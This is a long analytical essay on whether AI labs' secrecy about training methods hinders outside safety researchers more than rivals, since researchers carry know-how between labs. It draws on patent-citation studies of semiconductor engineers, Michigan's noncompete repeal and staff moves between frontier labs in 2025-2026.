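# Staff moves between AI labs, trade secrets and the exclusion of outside researchers

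## The argument about secrecy and hiring, step by step

Frontier developers, or frontier labs, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Ten years ago the leading developers published most of their research, but they now keep much of their knowledge about training secret, partly to protect their business and partly out of concern about misuse. However, their researchers often change employers and take what they know with them.

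Some people who work on AI safety conclude from this that secrecy may slow safety research (understanding and reducing the harm that models may do) more than capabilities research (making models more able). They argue that if know-how passes from one frontier developer to the next whenever somebody changes jobs, secrecy does little to hold back the companies that are racing each other. It mostly holds back researchers outside those companies, in universities, nonprofits and government bodies. These outsiders are also said to do much of the safety research.

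### How developers train a language model

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer gathers trillions of tokens, mostly from the web, and has the model repeatedly predict the next token. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output, to make its predictions slightly better. The result is a base model, which can continue any text but makes a poor assistant because it may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it.

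Post-training turns the base model into a product. Nathan Lambert, who works on post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, described the steps on the Lex Fridman Podcast in early 2025 (*Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*). The developer first trains the model on sample questions with good answers, so that it learns to respond in that form. Then people, or now other AI models, compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they pick.

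The newest step is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a form of trial and error. The model attempts the same mathematics problem or programming task many times. A program compares each answer with the known solution, or runs tests on the code, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct attempts. This step produces reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its version in a paper in January 2025. Lambert said American frontier labs had by then used the idea for several years without sharing every detail.

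### What they keep secret, and what nobody has written down

The argument about hiring concerns training know-how, which covers the methods, settings, data practices and practical judgement that go into a strong model. It doesn't concern the finished weights, which are the most obvious secret, though some developers release theirs for anyone to download.

According to Lambert, how a developer processes and filters its text affects the quality of the model more than anything else, while the training code determines how long training takes and how quickly a team can try things out. DeepSeek publishes a lot, but it released neither the data nor the code for its V3 model. It did release the weights and a paper detailed enough for other teams to improve their own training. Lambert said copying the model would cost far more without the data.

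Part of the know-how is tacit knowledge, which is skill that is not fully written down and so moves mainly with the person who has it. An engineer who has watched many training runs go wrong has some feel for which jumps in the error will pass and which are a reason to stop the run, and remembers the plausible ideas that the team tried and dropped. Papers seldom report either. To make training more efficient, DeepSeek's engineers reworked software at or below the level of CUDA, the layer through which programmers normally control Nvidia's chips. According to Lambert, few people in the world do that very well, and they work at only a few places. A company can learn from DeepSeek's paper that such work is possible, but by hiring one of those engineers it gets someone who can do it.

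A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A recipe for filtering training data could qualify, but an engineer's general skill usually does not, and much know-how falls in between. A noncompete clause is a contract term that bars an employee from joining a competitor for some time after leaving. Nearly all such clauses are unenforceable in California, where most of the large American labs are based, so an engineer there can leave one lab and join a rival immediately, as long as they leave the files and trade secrets behind.

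### The premises

Set out in order, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. *A frontier developer's training secrets soon reach its rivals, because the rivals hire its researchers.* The history of semiconductor engineers who changed employers bears on this, as do a change in Michigan's law on noncompete clauses, the moves between AI labs in 2025 and 2026, and xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI. RAND's security levels for AI developers give an idea of what stopping the leaks would take. Two cases of convergence, in which rivals arrived at the same methods or the same performance within a short time, test hiring against other explanations: one concerns two similar attention methods, the other the reasoning models that followed OpenAI's o1. A statistical study of 809 language models tests whether the know-how gets out at all.
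2. *The same secrets reach outsiders late or never.* Google DeepMind's limits on publication are the main test. The reviews of Anthropic by METR, an independent evaluator, show what outsiders can learn when a developer lets them in by agreement.
3. *Safety research depends on those secrets.* The test is what outside researchers manage to do without them, using open-weight models and whatever access the developers grant.
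4. *Outsiders do much of the safety research.* Counts of where safety researchers work, and of who moves in and out of the labs, test this directly.
5. *Therefore secrecy slows safety research more than it slows capabilities research.*

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because secrecy also slows outsiders' capabilities research. It follows only with the added premise that safety research suffers more from the outsiders' delay than capabilities research does, for instance because rival labs do nearly all the capabilities work that matters. That premise may well be true, but it needs its own evidence.

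The claim that outsiders do much of the safety research is already open to doubt. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes safety work as moving from universities to AI companies, as capabilities work did. Safety researchers inside a frontier lab see at least some of that lab's secrets, so secrecy hinders safety research less as more of the field works inside these labs.

### Where the argument comes from

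An early version of this argument was directed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on the theory of AI safety. In 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep its research private unless it had a reason to publish. A December 2019 objection to that policy starts from the claim that once more than two or three people know something, secrecy rarely contains it and instead changes how fast it spreads. On this view, the spread is uneven. A result may go unnoticed for years and then reach one person who sees why it matters and works in an organisation that has every means of circulating it.

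On this view, secrecy does the most damage among the secret-keeper's own allies. They are scattered and loosely organised, and each has to work out what they may tell whom, so ideas spread slowly and by rumour. Nobody can inform "those who need to know" because nobody has a list of them. A large, well-run adversary needs to get the secret only once and can then announce it in an internal newsletter. It is also better at keeping its follow-up work private, so the safety community learns little in return. Secrecy therefore removes the safety community's one advantage, which was its ability to take up new ideas and change course quickly.

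There is some testimony that secrecy did harm the allies in this way. *a quick list of some problems in ai alignment as a field* complains that for some research areas nobody outside MIRI knew what the institute had tried, or what had failed and why. This shows harm to allies, but it doesn't show that any adversary learned the secrets sooner, which is the other half of the objection and much harder to check.

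The objection also drew a good reply. Governments may be able to get whatever they want, but many capable researchers don't work for governments and have no spies. If a developer withholds an idea from them, progress on a potentially dangerous technology slows considerably. Companies such as Apple keep secrets well enough to benefit from them. The answer to the Apple example was that its secrets need to last only two or three years, and that a competitor who stole one could hardly use it openly without risking dismissals and lawsuits. But two or three years is a long time in AI, and a lab that kept a training method from its rivals for that long would gain a great deal.

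Both sides in 2019 were discussing a small nonprofit whose secrets could reach hostile states and large institutions, mainly through spying and gossip rather than recruitment. In the version about frontier labs, the labs keep the secrets, nearby rivals learn them by hiring, and safety researchers are left out. Both versions share the idea that information moves quickly between strong, well-connected organisations and slowly to scattered individuals.

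By 2023, independent safety researchers were worried about that position. OpenAI had stopped publishing the details of its models. Researchers who study the inner workings of models had to use outdated ones, and their findings might not carry over to larger models or new designs. One proposed remedy was a private research space, where independent researchers would sign confidentiality and noncompete terms in return for seeing the unpublished work of one or more safety-minded labs. But academics need to publish, and every extra member is another possible leak. According to the same proposal, the most promising safety research is also often hard to separate from capabilities research. If so, keeping a secret from outsiders slows both kinds of work, and it is hard to say which it slows more.

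Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, took the argument further in April 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defined AGI (artificial general intelligence) as an AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guessed that the public typically hears of a new frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists, and he expected developers to hide AGI for longer. During that time, a few dozen people would have to judge whether the system could be trusted. Kokotajlo had once opposed openness because he thought it would intensify the race, but had since decided that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway. He also thought the Chinese government would probably find out about the project even if the American public did not, just as the Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project while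 it was hidden from Congress.

This supports the claim of a lopsided delay, though the leak it describes is through espionage, not hiring. As a remedy, Kokotajlo wanted developers to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to their internal models, and to publish a safety case, a written argument for why the system does not endanger the public. Developers would keep the weights secure, and neither measure calls for publishing a training recipe. If outside safety researchers mainly lack access to the model and the safety case, a developer could provide both while keeping its training methods secret, and the premise that safety research depends on training secrets would be too strong.

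Konwinski restated the argument in 2026 in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objecting to a frontier that researchers can reach only by joining "a handful of secretive labs". On this view, safety comes from error correction, which requires many able people who can challenge one another's assumptions. But Konwinski also puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions and describes computing power on that scale as scarce. A university that learned all of a lab's secrets still could not train the model. Konwinski therefore asks for a research commons with money, computers and access to the best models, as well as openness. For some kinds of safety research, the main obstacle is lack of money, and ending secrecy would change little.

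### What industry observers say about hiring

None of these writings gives much evidence that hiring is how secrets reach rivals, but people who follow the industry closely have discussed it. Asked on the Lex Fridman Podcast about the theft of code and data, Lambert said that both are hard to take but that ideas are easy to take. He said Silicon Valley companies pay to hire one another's best people in large part to get the ideas they bring. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, agreed that taking code from another company is probably very difficult, and said ideas spread through job changes and house parties in San Francisco.

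Lambert's example was a researcher who had helped give Google's Gemini models a context length of one million tokens, the amount of text they could take in at once. The researcher had moved to Meta, and everyone was saying that Meta's next Llama model would have the same feature. The example shows what people in the industry expect a hire to bring, but it is weak evidence because Meta had yet to release the model and had its own reasons to want a longer context.

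Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on building language models, was more definite a year later in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for State of AI in 2026*. Raschka said that no company in 2026 would have a technology that no other company had, mainly because researchers keep changing labs, and that the differences would come from budgets and hardware. Lambert, the other guest, accepted that ideas flow fairly freely but thought that human effort and the culture of each organisation still hold labs back. A rival may know what to do and still need many months to get it working.

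Raschka also pointed out in that conversation that Moonshot, another Chinese company, had built its Kimi model on the same architecture as DeepSeek's. DeepSeek publishes its architecture, so Moonshot could use it without hiring anyone from DeepSeek. Two labs can also end up with the same method because each worked it out alone.

### An invented example

In this made-up example, a developer finds a better way to do reinforcement learning and tells nobody. A rival can get the method by hiring someone who knows it, which takes L months, or by discovering it independently, which takes D months. The rival therefore waits min(L, D) months, the smaller of the two. Outsiders get the method after P months, when somebody publishes it.

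Let L = 9, D = 12 and P = 24. The rival waits 9 months and the outsiders wait 24, so secrecy delays the outsiders 15 months longer than the rival, as the argument implies. Hiring accounts for only three of those 15 months, because the rival would have found the method by itself in month 12 if nobody had changed jobs.

The table changes one number at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Rival waits (months) | Outsiders wait (months) | Months that hiring saves the rival |
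|---|---|---|---|
| None (L = 9, D = 12, P = 24) | 9 | 24 | 3 |
| L = 30 | 12 | 24 | 0 |
| D = 6 | 6 | 24 | 0 |
| D = 36 | 9 | 24 | 15 |
| P = 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Raising L to 30 represents strict security or an enforceable noncompete clause. It gains the developer three months, because the rival discovers the method in month 12 anyway. The outsiders still wait twice as long as the rival, and no value of L can make the rival wait as long as they do while D stays at 12.

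With D = 6, the rival has the method before any hire could bring it. Outside researchers are now 18 months behind the rival, so the complaint about secrecy is stronger than before, even though the premise about hiring is false. In this case, a government ban on moves between labs would not slow the race. Independent discovery is therefore an alternative explanation to hiring, but it does not justify secrecy.

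Setting D at 36 makes hiring decisive, because without it the rival would have had to wait for publication in month 24. This is also the case in which stopping leaks would make a difference. If L were 30 as well, the rival would wait 24 months, as long as the outsiders, and the argument would fail. For that to happen, the secret must be hard both to take to another lab and to rediscover.

Early publication is the only change in the table that defeats the argument by itself. At P = 9, everybody waits nine months. Publishing even sooner would not put the outsiders ahead, since rivals read papers too, but private access could. If the developer showed the method to chosen outsiders after two months, under a confidentiality agreement that held, those outsiders would have it seven months before the rival.

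These figures measure the delay in getting a secret, but that delay harms only work that needs the secret. Suppose outsiders do half of all safety research, and half of their projects need the method. A quarter of safety research then waits 24 months, so the crude average delay across the whole field is six months. That is less than the rival's nine, so the conclusion fails even though the outsiders wait far longer than the rival. With these values of L, D and P, the average exceeds nine months only if the waiting projects make up more than three-eighths of all safety research. This calculation leaves out safety teams at rival labs, who also wait nine months if they need the method. Counting them would lower that threshold.

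## Engineers who changed employers: evidence from semiconductors and Michigan

Economists were asking whether employees take secrets with them when they change jobs long before language models existed. In 1962 Kenneth Arrow wrote that people who move between firms spread information, and that the law can only partly prevent this because an item of information is so hard to define. Later researchers tested the idea on chip makers and other technology firms. Most of them used patent records, which is a serious limitation in studying secrets because patents are published.

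### How quickly rivals found out

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield made the first systematic attempt to measure how quickly firms' information reached their rivals, using data from 100 American firms. Rivals generally knew about a firm's development decisions within 12 to 18 months and knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

Hiring accounts for only some of the knowledge that moves between firms. Engineers at different firms trade information, often because they expect something useful back. Suppliers and customers talk, and competitors read patents and take products apart. Purdue University describes a study in which firms that relied more on trade secrecy provoked more reverse engineering, because rivals who couldn't learn from publications, patents or partnerships studied the product instead.

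Companies in American industry therefore ordinarily had a lead of about a year, taking all these routes together. To measure how much hiring contributed, economists had to follow particular people and ideas.

### Patents as a trace of knowledge

A patent lists its inventors, related earlier patents, and usually the firm that owns it. If an engineer is named on one chip maker's patent in 1984 and on another's in 1987, economists infer that the engineer changed jobs. If the second firm's patents then start to cite the engineer's inventions from the first firm, economists infer that knowledge moved too.

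Patent citations are a rough guide to flows of knowledge. *Recruiting for Ideas* (Singh and Agrawal, 2010) points out that applicants add some of them to avoid lawsuits or clarify a claim, and that patent examiners add many others. Applicants also have reasons to leave citations out. Even so, in large samples citations match flows of knowledge quite well. The records of people also have gaps, because an engineer who becomes a manager at the new firm and stops patenting disappears from the data, however much they teach their colleagues. The date of a move is uncertain too, sometimes by years, because it falls somewhere between the engineer's last patent at one firm and their first at the next.

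Almeida and Kogut (1999), in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, used this method to trace citations to important semiconductor inventions. In some regions, especially Silicon Valley, nearby firms tended to build on these inventions more than distant firms did. This pattern was stronger where engineers moved more between firms in the same region, as one would expect if engineers carry ideas to their new employers. But regions with many job moves probably also have more informal talk between engineers and more shared suppliers, and a comparison of regions can't easily separate their effects from those of hiring.

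Whether knowledge spreads locally seems to depend on what kind it is. In the thesis *The localization of technological knowledge in the international semiconductor industry*, Almeida found that knowledge of how to design chips spread locally but knowledge of how to manufacture them did not. Manufacturing knowledge may have stayed inside the plants, or it may have spread everywhere through companies that sell equipment to all chip makers. Training a large model has elements of both design and manufacturing. A new attention method is a design that someone can explain in conversation, while keeping a run going on thousands of chips is more like operating a factory.

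In *Learning-by-hiring*, Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) studied the patents of engineers who had left American firms for foreign ones, to find out which hires bring knowledge with them. These engineers drew on their former firm's ideas more often than colleagues who had never worked there. Knowledge was more likely to pass between the firms when the hiring firm depended less on its own past research, when the recruit's expertise was far from what the firm already knew, and when the recruit worked outside the firm's core areas.

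A frontier lab that hires from another often meets none of these conditions. It already knows the field well and is likely to assign the recruit to its main product. If the pattern holds for AI, the same researcher would bring more new knowledge to a company just entering the field than to an established rival. This weakens the first premise somewhat, although even a small improvement in training can matter a great deal to a lab near the front.

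### Whether the firm learns or the recruit does the work

Citations after an inventor moves may not result from the move, because firms want to hire good inventors, whose patents other firms cite anyway. *Markets for Inventors*, a study of inventors at IBM, identifies the quality of their work as one influence on who left. A firm entering a new field may also hire from that field and read its patents at the same time, without one causing the other.

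Singh and Agrawal dealt with much of this by counting citations before the move as well as after it. They took 3,976 patents filed between 1981 and 1990 by lone inventors who later joined another firm. They paired each with a patent from the same year and technical class whose inventor did not change firms, and counted how often the mover's new firm cited each patent in the pair.

| Yearly citations per patent from the hiring firm | Before the move | After the move | Change |
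|---|---|---|---|
| Patents of inventors who moved | 0.0140 | 0.0396 | +0.0256 |
| Matched patents of inventors who stayed | 0.0051 | 0.0061 | +0.0010 |

The numbers are small because a given firm seldom cites a given patent in any one year. Before the move, the hiring firm was already citing the future recruits' patents nearly three times as often as the matched ones. Singh and Agrawal subtract the change in the second row from the change in the first, which leaves 0.0246 extra citations a year. In this method, called *difference-in-differences*, the comparison group shows what would probably have happened without the move, and the remaining change is the estimated effect.

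Their preferred estimate, which also allows for lasting differences between individual patents, is 0.0283 extra citations a year. This is a rise of 202%, so the firm's use of the recruit's earlier ideas roughly tripled. The journal version, *Recruiting for Ideas* (2011), reports a rise of 219%. Simply comparing the two groups after the move would have given a rise of 484%.

Singh and Agrawal then looked at who had written the citing patents, using 2,543 pairs that were matched more closely, including on how often the hiring firm had cited them before the move. Patents by the recruits, alone or in teams, accounted for 46% of the increase in citations. People who had previously patented with the recruits accounted for another 22%, and everyone else at the firm for the remaining 32%.

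So nearly half of what looks like a firm learning from a recruit is the recruit continuing their old work at the new firm. This share barely shrank over time, although one would expect it to fall quickly as colleagues pick up what the recruit knows. Recruits still accounted for more than a third of the citations to their earlier ideas up to eight years after they arrived. The figures probably understate learning a little, because a patent by the recruit and four new colleagues counts as the recruit's own, even though the four presumably learned something.

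If a recruit's idea has spread to colleagues, the firm can set several teams to work on it and keep using it after the recruit leaves. A firm that still depends on the recruit may lose the idea when that person goes. Singh and Agrawal suggest that this dependence gives recruits a strong position when they negotiate pay, and that they rather than the firm may capture much of the idea's value.

For the argument about AI secrecy, however, either kind of transfer is enough. If a researcher joins a rival lab and gets a secret training method working there, the rival benefits even if nobody else there could repeat the work. The difference matters later, when that researcher leaves or when a third lab wants the method and has only one more person it could hire who knows it.

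Singh and Agrawal prefer to say that hiring an inventor facilitates the use of the inventor's ideas rather than causes it. A firm might take up those ideas just as it hires the inventor for some other reason, and with their method they would wrongly attribute the use to the hire. Better evidence on cause would need something that changed how often engineers moved without otherwise affecting what firms wanted to learn.

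### Job-hopping and Michigan's mistake

Silicon Valley has long had a reputation for job-hopping, and California's refusal to enforce most noncompete clauses is one possible reason. AnnaLee Saxenian, in a history of the region, put average yearly turnover at its electronics firms above 35% in the 1970s. *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) used a monthly government survey of American workers to check the reputation. College-educated men in the Valley's computer industry changed jobs more often than those in computer clusters outside California. Fallick and colleagues found higher mobility in California only in computing, where they thought engineers could easily use their skills at another firm. They had no direct evidence that the law was responsible and could not rule out local culture.

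A legislative accident in Michigan provided a better test. A 1905 state law banned contracts that barred people from taking up a job or occupation. In March 1985 the legislature passed an antitrust reform that repealed a batch of old laws, including this ban on noncompete clauses. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, found no sign in more than twenty pages of legislative analysis that anyone had intended this. They also interviewed two Michigan lawyers who had written about the change at the time. One of them, Louis Rabaut, recalled, "We backed our way into it." Less than two years later, the legislature told courts to judge whether such clauses were reasonable, but it did not restore the ban.

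The new law was an accident that neither the engineers nor, as far as anyone can tell, their employers had asked for, so if engineers then moved less, the law is a likely cause. Marx and colleagues used patents to follow 98,468 inventors who had been active before the repeal, either in Michigan or in one of ten states, including California, that continued to restrict the clauses.

The rate at which inventors changed jobs levelled off in Michigan in the 1980s while it went on rising elsewhere, and the effect is the gap between the two rates. The size of the gap is less certain. In the 2008 draft, moves by inventors outside the car industry fell by 19.8% relative to the other states. *Non-compete Agreements*, a later review of this research by Marx and Fleming, gives a fall of 8.1% for Michigan workers. Both report a fall, and the result held up when the researchers allowed for the troubles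 of the car industry.

The change affected specialists most, as one might expect, since nearly all the employers who could use their skills compete with their current one. In the 2008 draft, inventors whose work was one standard deviation more concentrated in a few technical fields were a further 12.4% less likely to move. For those whose patents built more on their own firm's earlier patents, the further drop was 11.0%. Researchers who know how to train frontier models are specialists in both senses.

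Noncompete clauses often work without a lawsuit. Marx interviewed 52 patent holders in speech recognition, and a quarter of those who had signed a noncompete and then changed jobs had left the industry. None of those who left had been to court; they acted on what they thought their old employer might do. Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015), in *Regional disadvantage?*, found that the clauses also drove inventors from states that enforce them to states that do not, especially inventors whose work had more impact. A state that enforced the clauses to keep AI secrets from leaving could lose some of the people who know them.

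This evidence links the law to people's moves between employers, but the argument also depends on a link between those moves and the spread of knowledge. Marx and Fleming report a finding by Marx and Singh that knowledge spreads less where noncompete clauses are enforceable. Together with Singh and Agrawal's results, this makes it hard to argue that hiring has no effect on what rivals know.

But an effect of the size found in Michigan would protect a secret for only a short time. In the invented example above, a rival gets a training method by hiring after nine months and would discover it independently after twelve. Suppose that people who know the method leave for the rival at a steady rate, and the first to arrive brings it along. If that rate falls by 8.1%, the average wait grows from nine months to about 9.8. If it falls by 19.8%, the average wait grows to about 11.2 months, which is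 still less than the twelve the rival would need on its own.

The true protection is probably greater than this. Patent records include every change of employer, but noncompete clauses block only moves to competitors, and those moves may have fallen much further. The clauses also make people wait before joining a competitor. In a survey of 1,029 members of an engineers' association, the usual term was one or two years. A researcher who waited two years would bring skill and judgement to the competitor, but perhaps few secrets that still mattered.

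### What carries over to AI labs

Most of the large American AI labs still operate under the Californian law that covered the earlier computer firms, and researchers at different labs do similar work with similar tools. Fallick and colleagues attributed job-hopping in computing to how easily engineers could use their skills elsewhere. That explanation seems to fit AI research at least as well.

The evidence about knowledge carries over less easily. A patent is a public document, and the ideas in these studies were mostly public by the time the inventor moved. About three-quarters of the patents in Singh and Agrawal's main sample were granted within 833 days of application, and the sample included only moves in the third year or later. The hiring firm could have read most of the patents without hiring anyone, yet it used the ideas about three times as much after hiring the inventor.

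This supports the view that tacit knowledge moves with people, but it also complicates the case for asking labs to publish more. If a well-funded company made little use of a patented idea until it hired the inventor, a university may also make little use of a research paper without hiring its author. Publication would give outside researchers the ideas sooner, but they would still be at a disadvantage to a rival lab that can afford to hire the author. The comparison is inexact because a patent gives its owner legal control over the invention and a research paper does not.

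Patent citations are also a poor way to track how secrets spread between AI labs. A lab that keeps its recipe for filtering data secret doesn't patent it, so there is no patent for rivals to cite, even if they all know the recipe. The Michigan method is easier to reuse because it needs only a change in the law and a record of who worked where, but by itself it measures job moves, not whether knowledge moved with them.

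Singh and Agrawal also chose patents with a single inventor. This suited their purpose, but it makes hiring look as effective as it can be, because one person holds the whole idea. Dozens of people may contribute to a frontier training method, each knowing part of it well. A rival that hires one of them gets one part and must rebuild the rest or hire more people. But the rival may already have most of the other parts, in which case one recruit could be enough.

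These economists' estimates of when somebody moved could also be off by a year or two, while the disputed leads in AI are often a matter of months. With leads that short, their method could not show whether a rival caught up before or after its new recruit arrived.

Nearly all this research follows knowledge from one firm to another, so the largest gap is evidence about outside researchers. Marx and colleagues had university inventors in their data but only adjusted for them as a group, because noncompete clauses don't bind university employees.

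*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* does include universities. It uses citations to scientific papers to measure the most common delay before others cite a piece of research. This delay averaged three years between firms and universities, and between one university and another. Between firms, it was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for the same companies' technology. These delays are much longer than Mansfield's, in part because a firm can know about a rival's work for years before building on it.

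So for published science, universities were no further behind than rival firms, and may have been slightly ahead of them. This matches the row of the invented example in which early publication removes the outsiders' disadvantage. The finding does not cover work that a company never publishes, and none of these studies traced an unpublished method from a firm to a university.

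## Researchers moving between frontier AI labs, 2025 to 2026

The economists who studied chip engineers had to infer job changes from patents. Moves between AI labs are easier to follow, because companies announce their best-known recruits and reporters cover departures. But outsiders can't see what recruits tell their new colleagues, so evidence that know-how moved with them has to come from what the hiring lab did afterwards. Meta is the best test, because it hired many experienced people within a few weeks, soon after its own models had disappointed.

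### Meta's recruits in the summer of 2025

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. They had a poor reception, and senior staff left (Reuters, 2025). In June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% nonvoting stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data, and made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its first chief AI officer. According to Fortune (2026), Wang and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, then sought researchers for a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

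By 26 June 2025, Meta had reportedly hired four people from OpenAI. Three had helped set up OpenAI's Zurich office. The fourth, Trapit Bansal, had played a key role in starting OpenAI's work on reinforcement learning, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta reportedly recruits four former OpenAI researchers to its superintelligence lab* (2025). Gurman and Wagner (2025) reported that four more OpenAI researchers signed with Meta the next day.

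On 30 June, Zuckerberg named eleven recruits in a memo. Seven came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, and one each from Anthropic and the startup Sesame, according to eWeek's *Meta’s New Superintelligence Division*. Palazzolo and Huang's *What Zuckerberg's New AI Team is Good At* put the total that week at 14 researchers and two executives, mostly from OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered his staff bonuses of $100 million, though Zuckerberg disputed some of the reported pay figures.

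Several of these recruits soon left, some for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. Anyone who went back could tell OpenAI what Meta was working on, so the hiring may have helped each company learn about the other's work.

### From OpenAI to Thinking Machines and back

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, announced the startup Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. By then she had reportedly hired 20 people from OpenAI. The company raised about $2 billion that July, but it had trouble keeping its founders. Andrew Tulloch left for Meta late in the year.

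On 14 January 2026, OpenAI announced that Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz were returning from Thinking Machines. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) cites reports from the next day that two more researchers were leaving, one of them for OpenAI. In July, Lilian Weng became the fourth Thinking Machines co-founder to leave within a year, reportedly for OpenAI.

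These returns probably carried fewer secrets than the number of researchers suggests. The researchers had worked at OpenAI before, so they could mainly bring back what the startup had learned in a year or so, and the startup had already published some of its work on training methods. Zoph had been OpenAI's vice president for post-training research, but came back as head of enterprise sales and left again by June. Metz and Schoenholz were to report to Zoph, on the product side of the company. Training secrets were more likely to have moved when the researchers first left OpenAI for the startup.

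### Google DeepMind's losses in June 2026

On 17 June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, announced he was moving to OpenAI. Google had reportedly paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring him and some colleagues back from their startup, Character.AI, according to Reuters' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (2026). Two days later, John Jumper said he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Jumper had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed him to Anthropic.

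Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts*, attributes a fall of more than 5% in Google's share price the next Monday to the departures of Shazeer and Jumper. The fall shows that investors valued the two researchers, but it doesn't show whether investors feared losing secrets or losing the researchers' future work.

Shazeer's move fits the argument about secrecy better than Jumper's does. Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models. He also helped lead Gemini, so he would have known how Google trained it. Jumper is best known for work on proteins, and Anthropic wants to do more in biology. Song and colleagues found that recruits tend to bring more knowledge when their expertise is new to the firm, so Anthropic could learn a lot from Jumper, but perhaps not much about how Google trains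 a language model.

Google's trouble also began before the two left. Kahn reports that its best models often ranked outside the top five by then, and that current and former staff complained of bureaucracy. If researchers leave a lab because it is falling behind, comparing labs before and after such moves will make the departures look more damaging than they were.

### How often people move

*OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reports figures from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that analyses hiring in technology. Of the people each company had hired in the previous two years, Anthropic had kept 80%, Google DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way, and the ratio for DeepMind and Anthropic was almost eleven to one.

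The British company Zeki Data made a larger count, using public information compiled in August 2026 to follow 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, of the people who left DeepMind in the previous twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Three direct rivals received 60% of the leavers, which strongly supports the claim that experienced people reach competitors. The article doesn't give the number of leavers or break down the other 40%. Anyone in that group who joined a university or a nonprofit would have carried know-how to outsiders.

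Zeki's headline measure is the number of people a company hires for each one who leaves.

| Company | Period | Hires for each departure |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Second quarter of 2023 | about 12 |
| Google DeepMind | Third quarter of 2026 | about 2 |
| Meta | 2025 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 5.7 |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 22 |

This ratio helps show whether a company is growing, but it is a poor guide to leaks. A lab that hires 220 people and loses ten has a ratio of 22, and one that hires 20 and loses ten has a ratio of 2, but both lose ten people to other employers. Anthropic's high ratio partly reflects its fast growth. Zeki puts the annual growth of Anthropic's research and engineering staff at 152%, compared with 27% at DeepMind.

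Nolan also reports that language-model specialists made up 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind and 15.6% of those who joined. If two people joined for each one who left, about 31 specialists arrived for every 19 who departed. That would be a net gain, not the net loss Nolan describes, although specialists' share of the staff may have fallen. Only the departures matter for the spread of secrets, because hiring new specialists does not undo what rivals have learned from those who left.

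Zeki's count relies on public information, so it may miss people who don't list their jobs online. It also excludes managers and executives, so it could leave out a vice president such as Shazeer. The count probably describes ordinary researchers fairly well and the few people who know a whole training programme less well.

*Pathways to AGI*, a 2026 study, maps the links between the organisations behind frontier models and the people in them. It describes a small, dense network in which OpenAI is the source and destination of more moves than any other organisation. The map also includes investments and research collaborations, so its density reflects more than hiring.

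### What wider employment records add

Two academic studies cover far more people, but most of those people don't work at frontier labs. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) draws on a database of about 535 million employment records in 58 countries. It counts a job as AI-related if the title or description contains any of 213 terms, and it traces moves between listed companies within the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022.

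In 2010, the tenth of firms that took in the most AI workers received 55.8% of all moves by AI workers. By 2022, the top tenth's share had risen to 73.0%. For other workers, the top tenth's share stayed at about 83%, so AI hiring became more concentrated but remained less concentrated than hiring of other workers.

The group of leading firms also changed more often in AI. Li and colleagues ranked firms using PageRank, which gives a firm a high score if it hires from other high-scoring firms. In the United States, 72.6% of the top tenth in AI stayed in that group the next year, compared with 90.5% for other kinds of work. A company outside the leading group can therefore join it by hiring, as Meta later tried to do among frontier labs.

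The study cannot show whether this happens among frontier labs, because it includes only listed companies and ends in 2022. OpenAI and Anthropic were private, so their hires are missing. Walmart and General Motors are among the ten most central American firms. Li and colleagues found that more central firms were worth slightly more the following year, but they point out that good prospects could attract both workers and investors. They did not measure whether any knowledge moved between firms.

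Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) came closer to measuring that in *AI Spillover is Different*. They used about 460 million job records to see where 3,502 listed American companies hired their AI workers from between 2010 and 2023. For each company, they calculated the average share of AI workers at the firms it had hired from, giving more weight to firms that supplied more recruits. They then tested whether this share was related to the company's sales, after allowing for its own capital, materials and staff.

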